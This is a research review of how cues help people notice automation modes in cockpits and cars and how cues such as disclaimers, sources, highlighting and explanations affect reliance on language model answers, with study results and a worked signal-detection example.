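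Eye-tracking can overstate a pilot's awareness for several possible reasons. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that a pilot's eyes may rest on a display while the pilot is thinking about a radio message or an upcoming holiday. A pilot may also read the label correctly but not know what the mode will do. In the 747 study, many of those who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why. Eye-tracking can also understate awareness, because people can notice a change from the corner of their eye.

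Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye-tracking with other measures, and suggest that the best single measure may be whether the pilot takes the right action. A pilot who changes the mode in time has almost certainly noticed and understood it. If the pilot does nothing, eye-tracking and a few questions can help find where the process failed. A designer could test any interface the same way, by changing the state without telling the user and checking whether the user acts differently.

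### Asiana flight 214

In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft had been too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode he expected to bring it down faster. But the crew had set an altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot started to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the aircraft's speed.

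The pilot believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at its target speed of 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103 knots. The display showed HOLD throughout, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode. By the time they realised how slow and low they were, it was too late to climb away.

A clearer label might have helped. "Hold" describes what happens to the levers, but a pilot could easily think it means the automation is holding the speed. The label's position may matter too. In the studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots on autopilot approaches spent only 2 to 5% of their time looking at the mode labels, compared with 11 to 31% looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. A designer could mark the speed reading itself whenever the automation is controlling it, so that pilots would see the mode when they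 checked their speed. This might well not have saved flight 214, because the crew also failed to notice the falling speed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, not monitoring the speed properly and taking too long to abandon the landing. It also listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described them well enough.

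### Cues for touch and the edge of vision

If pilots are too busy to look at a label, a designer can try to reach them through another sense. Sklar and Sarter tested this with 21 flight instructors in a simulator. When the automation changed mode, a third of them got only the usual visual cue, a third got only a vibration from a small device on the wrist, and the rest got both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the instructors with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, and both groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. The groups with vibration also reacted faster, usually by about a second, and in one case they took two seconds instead of five.

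Nikolic and Sarter tried visual cues that pilots could notice without looking straight at them. One was a more conspicuous version of the standard mode label, and the other was a strip of colour along the bottom of both screens. Pilots noticed more changes with either cue than with the standard label, but they still missed a considerable number, and the advantage of vibration was greatest when they were busiest. Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that neither kind of cue made pilots worse at their other tasks, such as staying on course or spotting other aircraft.

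A later experiment in the same laboratory helps explain the limits of the visual cues. People noticed a new signal at the edge of their vision less often when it appeared against a moving background with objects of a similar colour. Cockpit displays usually have backgrounds like this, as do many computer screens. A coloured strip that works well in a mock-up with a plain background may therefore work less well in the finished product.

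The cues also indicated which kind of mode change had occurred. Vibration on the inside of the wrist meant one kind and vibration on the outside meant another, and pilots confused them in only 7 of 168 cases. With the visual cues, which used different colours, they misidentified 1 of 576. Because pilots seldom missed a vibration but often missed a colour, a designer could use vibration to attract attention and colour or text to explain the change, although these studies did not test that combination. Both studies asked pilots to distinguish only two kinds of change, and a dozen kinds of vibration would probably be harder to learn.

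Vibration has other weaknesses. Pilots sometimes didn't feel it while using that arm to operate the controls, and the normal shaking of an aircraft could hide it. The 83% is also a rough figure, because each group had only seven people. A cue that works in an experiment may become annoying in daily use, and people may learn to ignore it, as they do with many phone notifications.

A cue that people can't ignore also interrupts them. Sarter describes a study by McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people who were busy with another task. When people had to respond immediately, they dealt with the interruption promptly but made more mistakes in the original task. When they could choose the timing, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but sometimes waited too long to deal with the interruption. An immediate interruption makes sense when a mode change could soon do irreparable damage.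 For most other changes, it is better to let people finish what they are doing.

A signal could also vary with how likely a problem is. Sarter cites research in which an alarm distinguished between a possible, a probable and a certain failure. When people were busy, the alarm helped them decide whether to stop what they were doing, and it worked better than one that was only on or off.

### Drivers, who get little training

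Many cars can now steer within their lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must still watch the road. Each function can switch off separately, for example when the lane markings fade. Airline pilots spend weeks learning a new aircraft, but a driver may get only a short demonstration at the dealership or a manual they never read.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, published two studies in 2019. In one, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class and answered questions about what the car was doing. Half had first received a brief explanation of the dashboard icons. Both groups could generally tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most of those without the explanation had trouble telling when the steering function was inactive.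 Those with it did better, but often could not say why the function had stopped.

Most people in both groups also struggled when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. The explanation taught them what the icons meant, but not how far away the sensors could detect a vehicle. As with the pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did not change it, reading the display correctly was not enough to predict what the machine would do. The volunteers were not driving, and the questions directed them to the dashboard, so drivers on a real road would probably notice less.

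The other study was about the names of these systems. The institute asked more than 2,000 drivers whether it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system, giving them its name but not its manufacturer. For "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% thought it would be safe, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. One of those was Cadillac's "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. The name of a system that required hands on the wheel therefore encouraged more confidence than the name of one that did not. The survey measured first impressions, which owners may later correct, but a name is often the first cue people get, and they see it every time they use the product.

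### Lapses of attention or poor coordination

Researchers disagree about why automation surprises happen, which affects the cues they recommend. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts two explanations. One attributes a surprise to the difference between what an individual pilot did and what a good pilot should have done, which is often a lapse of attention. The other holds that the crew, automation, procedures and training produce understanding together, so a surprise is a sign that they are not working well together.

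There is good evidence that attention matters. Mumaw and Billman describe an analysis by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry group, of 18 accidents and serious incidents in which crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In every case, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand, sometimes because they had chosen to do paperwork. But pilots presumably also do paperwork on many flights that end safely, and the analysis did not compare those flights with the 18 events. It also found other causes, including poor alerts, faulty sensor data and pilots who did not understand the automation.

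People who favour the first explanation tend to recommend improving monitoring by training pilots where to look and requiring them to call out changes. The callouts recorded in the 737 study cast doubt on such rules. It is also unclear what the training should teach, because Mumaw and colleagues found that no study had established what pattern of looking across the whole cockpit distinguishes a skilled pilot.

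They argue that good monitoring depends on knowing what to expect. For example, pilots have to set the local air pressure on the altimeter before landing. If a pilot enters 30.22 inches of mercury instead of 29.22, the aircraft will be about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The wrong number looks normal, so the pilot cannot spot the mistake just by looking at it. A pilot who has followed the weather reports at the destination and written down a likely value is much more likely to catch the mistake. A display could help by showing the expected value next to the one entered.

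Woods and Sarter attribute many accidents to poor coordination between people and machines that each did roughly what they were supposed to do. They object to the usual choice between blaming the pilot and blaming "over-automation". They note that designers often respond to such accidents by saying that the system "performed as designed". This may be true, but it doesn't help if the design left the crew unable to tell what the system was doing. They recommend automation that communicates better with its users, and more training, including time for pilots to explore how the automation behaves in unusual situations. Airlines often use new automation as a reason to shorten training instead.

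Woods and Sarter also point out that automation takes more work to deal with when something goes wrong, which is when people have the least time for it. Designers should therefore test a cue on busy people. Testers with nothing else to do may notice nearly everything, so the designer will learn little about whether people notice the cue when they need it.

Dekker supports the second explanation with an accident for which the crew had no relevant training or written guidance, and experience was unlikely to have prepared them. Telling those pilots to pay more attention would not have given them the knowledge they lacked. In a survey that Robert de Boer and Dekker published in 2017, airline pilots' descriptions of their own surprises also fitted this explanation well. But pilots could describe only the surprises they noticed, so the survey leaves out unnoticed mode changes, and lapses of attention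 are probably most common among those.

The eye-tracking studies suggest that both sides are partly right. Pilots did not look at 30 to 40% of mode changes, which is a problem of attention whatever the cause. Yet nine pilots did nothing after looking at the label for a mode that would stop their aircraft from descending. A vibrating wristband could help with the missed changes, but it would only have directed those nine pilots to a label they had already seen.

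To find out whether users overlook a cue or misunderstand it, a designer can point it out and ask them to predict what the system will do next. If most users answer correctly but miss the cue in normal use, a more noticeable cue is likely to help. If most answer wrongly, the designer should reword the cue, explain the mode better or remove the mode.

### Comparing the cues

| Cue | Effect | Setting | Strength of evidence |
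|---|---|---|---|
| Control the user holds down | Fewer mode errors than with keys or a latching pedal | Text editor; 24 people, then 15 | Good for short tasks with two modes; both experiments come from one laboratory |
| Colour of the whole screen | Fewer mode errors, but a smaller effect than the pedal; no added benefit for experts using the pedal | Text editor; 24 people | Moderate; one experiment |
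| Sound with each keystroke | A third fewer mode errors | Text editor | Limited; one experiment |
| Small text label | Pilots did not look at 31 to 40% of changes within 20 seconds | Airliner simulators; 20 pilots and six crews | Good; two studies agree |
| Spoken callout | Pilots called out 146 of 521 changes, and had checked the label first for 32 | Airliner simulator; six crews | Moderate evidence that pilots skip the check; no comparison with flights without the rule |
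| Disappearance of an indicator | Some pilots took minutes to notice | Airliner simulator; 20 pilots | Weak; the researchers did not measure the delay |
| Vibration on the wrist | Pilots noticed nearly all changes, compared with 83% for visual cues alone | Flight simulator; 21 instructors | Moderate; small groups and no long-term use |
| Colour at the edge of vision | Pilots noticed more changes than with the standard label, but missed more than with vibration | Flight simulator; instructors | Moderate; less effective against a busy background |
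| Dashboard icons with a brief explanation | More people could tell when steering assistance was off, but many could not say why | Videos of driving; 80 people | Limited; no one was driving |
| Product name | 48% thought hands-free driving was safe with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for other names | Survey; over 2,000 drivers | Good for first impressions; says little about behaviour on the road |

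## Choosing cues from experiments with language models

The cues in cockpits and text editors mostly showed the state of a machine, while researchers who study language models have mostly tested cues about the answer itself, such as a warning that it may be wrong or a link to a source that supports it.

### How a cue can reduce over-reliance and still do harm

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without a cue, users accept 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. After the designer adds a warning, they accept 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

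| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 70 |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The designer could truthfully report that the warning cut over-reliance by a third, even though users now reject 20 right answers instead of 4 and make 11 fewer correct decisions overall.

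The last row separates wariness from discrimination. *D-prime* comes from signal detection theory, which treats each answer as giving the user an impression of how likely it is to be right. These impressions form one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, and the user accepts anything above some threshold. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

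d-prime = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 95% becomes 1.64. A user who only becomes stricter raises the threshold, which lowers both shares but leaves d-prime unchanged. If the users in the example had only become stricter, they would have accepted about 8 wrong answers along with the 60 right ones. They accepted 10, so the warning made them warier without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

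The difference between the two shares is a simpler measure of discrimination, but it can mislead here because it also depends on how strict users are. When users accept nearly everything, the two shares can't differ much, so greater strictness alone would have raised the difference from 20 to about 37 percentage points. The actual rise, to 25 points, is therefore not evidence of better discrimination. The simple difference is reliable only for comparing groups that accept about the same number of answers overall.

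A designer might still want the warning even though it lowers the number of correct decisions, because it reduces total harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A real trial would need more data, because with only 20 wrong answers in each condition, a fall of 0.3 in d-prime could easily be chance.

### Three trials that counted both kinds of error

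Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in plain form, with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument that implied an answer without stating it. About half of the LSAT advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, because they couldn't detect reliance when the two matched.

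In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared the answers with GPT-4o and made half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested 192 graduates on eight medical questions. GPT-4o-mini had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and each of the other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Everyone could open links and search the web.

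| Cue | Trial | Right answers accepted, without → with cue | Wrong answers accepted, without → with cue | D-prime, without → with cue | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 0.26 → 0.36 | Longer |
| Shaded words | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% | 0.90 → 1.02 | No significant change |
| Score for whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% | 0.90 → 0.60 | No significant change |
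| Score for each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% | 0.90 → 0.87 | No significant change |
| Sources | Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | −0.33 → 0.15 | 11 seconds longer for right answers, 30 for wrong ones |
| Explanation | Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | −0.33 → −0.17 | No significant change |
| Sources and explanation | Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues | 67% → 80% | 78% → 77% | −0.33 → 0.10 | 15 seconds longer for right answers, 33 for wrong ones |
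| Disclaimer | Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.26 → 0.70 | About the same |
| Implied answer | Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 0.26 → 0.53 | Much longer |

The d-prime values are rough because they come from percentages pooled across people, and the researchers did not test them for significance. They can be used to compare a cue with its own baseline, but not to compare one trial with another. In the Theta trial, d-prime is negative without a cue because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

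### Words that express doubt

An assistant can express uncertainty in the answer itself. The main experiments on this are from 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced, so their results are now mostly of historical interest.

Wording strongly affects whether people accept an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. Only 4% relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, even though it sounds almost the same as "I'm pretty sure it's". Expressions of doubt therefore help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If an assistant begins every answer with "I'm not sure", people will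 look up nearly every answer.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases with 404 people who used an AI search engine to answer medical questions. First-person expressions of doubt reduced over-reliance and made people's own answers more accurate. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, an impersonal version, like "there is uncertainty", worked less well.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how confident people were in answers from three language models, rather than whether they accepted them. They compared this with the models' own confidence, calculated from the models' internal probabilities. People's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's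 confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This approach can work only as well as the confidence score behind it. Even if answers with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time, the score can be poor at identifying which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a 25% error rate would have to discard more than half of its right answers to bring the rate down to 5%. It also cites results for a widely used method that asks a model the same question several times and checks whether the meaning of the answer changes. On average, this method has a 79% chance of giving a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With the bell curves described above, that corresponds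 to a d-prime of about 1.1. A user who knows nothing about the subject can do no better than that, even by following the score perfectly, but someone with relevant knowledge might.

### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Highlighting is more specific than a sentence expressing doubt, because it marks the part of the answer that may need checking. The software usually highlights words that the model gave a low probability when generating them. A low probability can mean that the model was uncertain about a fact, or just that several phrasings would have worked equally well.

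*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) compared three versions of an AI code-completion tool in a study with 30 programmers. One version had no highlights, one highlighted the words with the lowest probabilities, and one highlighted the words that a second model predicted a programmer would change. The third version helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted edits. A designer who wants to copy it needs records of users' past corrections, which are easier to collect for code than for medical advice.

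The two more recent trials used probabilities and got different results. On the LSAT questions, highlighting made people accept less wrong advice but probably also less right advice. They also took longer and rated the assistant as less accurate and less helpful. In the medical trial, shading words made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The red text may have alarmed people in the LSAT trial. In the medical trial, people could move a slider to hide lightly shaded words, and some may have taken the unshaded parts as confirmed. Neither trial tested these explanations.

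People who saw scores for each reasoning step searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without a cue, and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But it seems to have replaced some checking, and their answers were no more accurate than the other group's. A single score for the whole answer did not help either. The model had supplied these scores itself, and models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

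### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources had the most encouraging effect of any cue in the Theta trial. When answers came with links and no explanation, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They also spent more time on the questions, particularly when the answer was wrong, which suggests that some of them found a conflict and tried to resolve it.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open one. They also took about twice as long overall. Some of this difference is probably because people who open links may be more careful anyway. People who opened a link still got 63% of these questions wrong, although the pages were real, relevant and generally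 accurate.

Links can also raise users' confidence even when nobody reads them. Some participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible, and others took a missing link as a warning sign. The effect on confidence helps only when the assistant provides links more often, or provides better ones, for right answers than for wrong ones. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could make over-reliance worse, but their trial did not include any.

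An answer can also contradict itself. Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. Still, software could find and highlight contradictions, which would at least give users something definite to check.

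### Explanations

An explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the Theta trial, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When an answer already had links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by another 7 points and of wrong answers by another 9.

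Many users also mistake a model's explanation for a description of how it arrived at its answer. Before the main trial, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many of them made this mistake. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects how the model produced the answer. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. The researchers got the explanations for Theta's wrong answers by asking GPT-4o why those answers were correct.

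A different approach is to explain how the software works, but this did not make people better at rejecting flawed suggestions in the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues.

### General disclaimers

A permanent disclaimer is easy to add, and on the LSAT questions it worked better than highlighting or an implied answer. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice and adapt it to their own problem. Compared with people who didn't see it, those who did accepted less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, and took about as long. Their confidence also rose less when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice, which did not happen with the other cues.

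There is reason to be cautious about that result. Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted. The disclaimer improved this ratio with a p-value of 0.04, but they compared the ratio twelve times across cues, tasks and definitions of reliance, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. The ratio can also improve just because people become warier of all advice. In the worked example at the start, it rises from 1.27 to 1.50 while the number of correct decisions falls.

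Other trials are less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses. A "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning had no significant effect on how often they took its advice. Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information. This made them more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims influenced them about as much as before.

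A longer warning lowers trust without necessarily improving judgement. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health information. The cards reduced trust by about 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they dealt specifically with health. Overall, they did not make people more confident about when to rely on an assistant, though confidence rose among those who knew more about AI and fell among those who disliked analytical thinking. Nobody in the trial had to accept or reject an answer, so it is unclear whether the lower trust would have led to better decisions.

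Warnings that describe where the system tends to fail are more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on an AI more appropriately in three subject areas. A warning like "often miscounts items in long lists" gives users a reason to check some answers and accept others, unlike the general warning "can make mistakes."

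### Making users answer first

A designer can also require people to think about a question before they see the assistant's answer. Psychologists call steps like this *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that these steps could reduce over-reliance on an AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. That experiment predates ChatGPT, and the AI's suggestions were much simpler than the long, fluent answers people now receive.

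Everyone in the trial by Bo and colleagues answered first, so it cannot show how much answering first helps. It does show that answering first is not enough on difficult questions. People who saw plain advice still switched to wrong advice in 56% of the cases where it differed from their own answer. Many of them had been wrong to begin with, since only 36% of first answers were correct. With advice, 46% were correct, but 62% would have been if people had always sided with whichever was right, their own answer or the advice.

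The implied answer was a related attempt to make people think. For the jars, the advice gave every step of a calculation except the final figure. Counting any movement towards the advice as reliance, the broadest definition, people followed harmful advice in 57% of cases instead of 85%. But they also followed helpful advice less often (67% instead of 91%), and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt. People who were satisfied with their own estimate may not have thought the extra arithmetic worthwhile, and a busy user would probably have even less patience with it.

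### Behaviour that accompanies over-reliance

An assistant could watch for signs that a user is accepting answers too readily, instead of showing everyone the same cue. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used GPT-4 for three tasks: ranking items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to include false information and to defend it if challenged. They measured over-reliance by how much of the false information ended up in people's work or, for the ranking, how much worse people did with GPT-4 than without it.

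Software then divided each recording into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers found five patterns by keeping only the groups whose average over-reliance also held for people whose data they had set aside.

| Behaviour | Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copies or pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes with edits |
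| Reading the task | Article and trip | Pattern absent | Read the instructions carefully before doing anything else |
| Consulting the answer | Ranking | Returned to the chat for each item | Read the answer once, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then questioned the assistant | Pattern absent |

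The last pattern is surprising because hesitation looks like healthy doubt. These people noticed that something might be wrong, but asked the same assistant about it. "It convinced me," one wrote. GPT-4 was following instructions to defend its errors, so an ordinary assistant might have corrected itself more often. But when Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues observed 16 people using an unmodified ChatGPT, asking follow-up questions also helped little. The participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases.

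Liu and colleagues suggest using these patterns as triggers, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes a long passage, but they did not test this. The patterns may also reflect a 15-minute time limit or low motivation. More importantly, GPT-4 gave false information in every task, so the study cannot be used to tell over-reliance from efficient use of a good answer. Someone who copies a correct paragraph produces the same clicks as someone who copies a false one. A trigger based on copying alone would interrupt both, and might only make people warier, like the warning in the worked example.

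### Advisers backed by an organisation

People may scrutinise an airline's chatbot less than a general assistant because they expect the airline to know its own rules. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, most of which used general assistants or simulated advice, and found little evidence on this. They conclude that nobody has yet established whether an organisation's backing makes people less careful.

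The review distinguishes between trials that measure whether people suspect an error, whether they check the answer, and whether they rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few directly measured suspicion, so when a cue fails, the designer often cannot tell whether people ignored it, checked and found nothing, or found the error and used the answer anyway. A clearer cue might help in the first case, and a link to the exact paragraph might help in the second.

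An organisation also cannot assume that a disclaimer protects it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues note that organisations often advertise an assistant as reliable and then add a disclaimer that it may be wrong, which gives users opposite cues.

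More accurate models will not necessarily solve the problem. The review describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people tried to identify what might be wrong with a fictional patient. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual sources. When given the cases directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

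### Planted errors, short sessions and old models

In the three main trials, about half of the answers were wrong, which lets researchers detect changes in over-reliance with fewer answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 75% to 50%, a trial needs about 58 wrong answers in each group. That takes about 116 answers per group if half are wrong, but about 2,900 if one in 50 is wrong.

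A high error rate in an experiment makes cues that encourage suspicion look better than they are. If half of the answers in the worked example had been wrong, the same warning would have raised the number of correct decisions from 60 to between 62 and 63 per 100. The warning lowers that number only when more than about 56% of answers are right, which is presumably true of any assistant that people choose to use.

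The results from the Theta trial also change when errors are rarer. The following figures hold if people accept the same shares of right and wrong answers at every error rate.

| Answer shown with | Correct decisions if 50% of answers are right | Correct decisions if 90% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 53% | 69% |
| Sources and explanation | 52% | 74% |

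Sources alone work best for the unreliable assistant, but for the better one they do worse than an explanation alone. The assumption is doubtful, however, because people who rarely encounter errors may stop opening links, which would make sources less useful than the table indicates. They may also accept more right answers without any cue, which would leave less room for an explanation to help.

The trials were also short, typically taking about 10 to 25 minutes, and participants in the Theta trial never learned which of their decisions were right. At work, people see the same disclaimer hundreds of times and may stop reading it, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. They may also learn from their mistakes, a benefit that a short trial cannot measure. Participants in the main trials saw answers prepared in advance and could not continue the conversation. They had little at stake beyond a small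 payment, whereas someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to check the answer.

Finally, the models are out of date. When Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues prepared their answers in summer 2024, ChatGPT gave no sources for any of the questions, so they took links from Perplexity instead. Assistants now often add links after a search. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often in a short answer, so users would see fewer signs of an error. How often people open links may have changed less, but that also needs a new trial.

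### Displays of operating conditions

None of these trials tested showing users an operating condition, such as whether the assistant searched the web or how much of a document it read. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed do not appear to have done so either. The closest is an experiment by Kaate and colleagues with invented customer profiles that answered product researchers' questions. Some questions had no answer in the underlying data, and the cue was a statement that no data existed. Sources may suggest that the assistant ran a search, but Theta's links came from a different product and did not show how GPT-4o had produced the answer.

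Results for confidence cues may not apply to cues about operating conditions. A confidence score is an estimate and is often wrong, while the software can record exactly how many pages of a contract it passed to the model. But the user still has to work out what the page count means for the answer. "Read pages 1 to 40 of 80" is a reason to doubt an answer that the contract has no termination clause, but not an answer that there is one on page 12, which the user can check in a few seconds.

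A designer could test such a display by using the same contract questions when the model has received the whole document and when it has received only half. Some users would see how much the model had read, some would see a general disclaimer, and the rest would see neither. Each group would need to see both right and wrong answers, either at a realistic error rate or at an artificial one that the analysis corrects for. If the display works, users who see it should be less willing than those who see neither message to accept "there is no such clause" after a partial reading, but just as willing after a full one. If they are less willing in both cases, the display has only the effect of a general disclaimer.

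## Judging which cockpit findings apply to language models

An assistant's software can display a page count from its own records, much as a cockpit displays the autopilot's mode, but it usually has no record of whether an answer is right. Designers therefore have to judge the research on pilots finding by finding, working out what information a mode display needs and whether their assistant's software has it.

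### Six premises of a mode display

An airliner's autopilot meets six conditions, at least roughly:

1. It has a limited number of modes, and its engineers have listed them.
2. It keeps a record of the mode it is in.
3. The mode determines how it responds to the next input or event.
4. The display copies the record, so the label doesn't depend on the autopilot composing an account of itself.
5. The crew has trained on the system, which stays the same from one flight to the next.
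6. If the crew misreads the mode, the aircraft soon behaves in a way that reveals the mistake.

An assistant meets these conditions for some things a user might want to know but not for others.

| Premise | Whether it searched | Which model answered | Permission setting | Whether this answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, listed states | Yes | Yes, at any one time | Yes | Nobody can list what leads to a wrong answer |
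| The system has a record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The state fixes the behaviour | Partly; a search can find the wrong page | Only on average | Yes, if software enforces it | No setting guarantees a right answer |
| The display is separate | Yes, if software writes it | Yes, if software writes it | Yes, if software writes it | No, if the model rates itself |
| Trained user, stable system | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
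| Mistakes soon show | Sometimes | Seldom | Often, once an agent acts | Sometimes, as when code fails to run |

The chatbot in the WildChat study is a simple example of a favourable case. Its operators could have listed its missing abilities beside the text box. O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling users about a product's abilities outside the conversation.

Findings about noticing apply to states like these with little change. Pilots often didn't look at the mode label after pressing a button themselves, and someone who has just switched on web search may be equally unlikely to check that it stayed on.

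### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Even if no display can mark the wrong answers, users might learn from experience which kinds of question to check. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what makes this easy or hard. They use *error boundary* to mean the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

Participants played a game in which objects came down an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A player could accept Marvin's judgement, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the answer for no gain or loss. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. Each condition had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter.

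Players did better when a short description covered all the errors. One player faced a Marvin that failed on every small circle. After some losses she began overriding it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes in the first half of the game. Players scored lower when the errors needed two descriptions, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally when the objects had more visible features.

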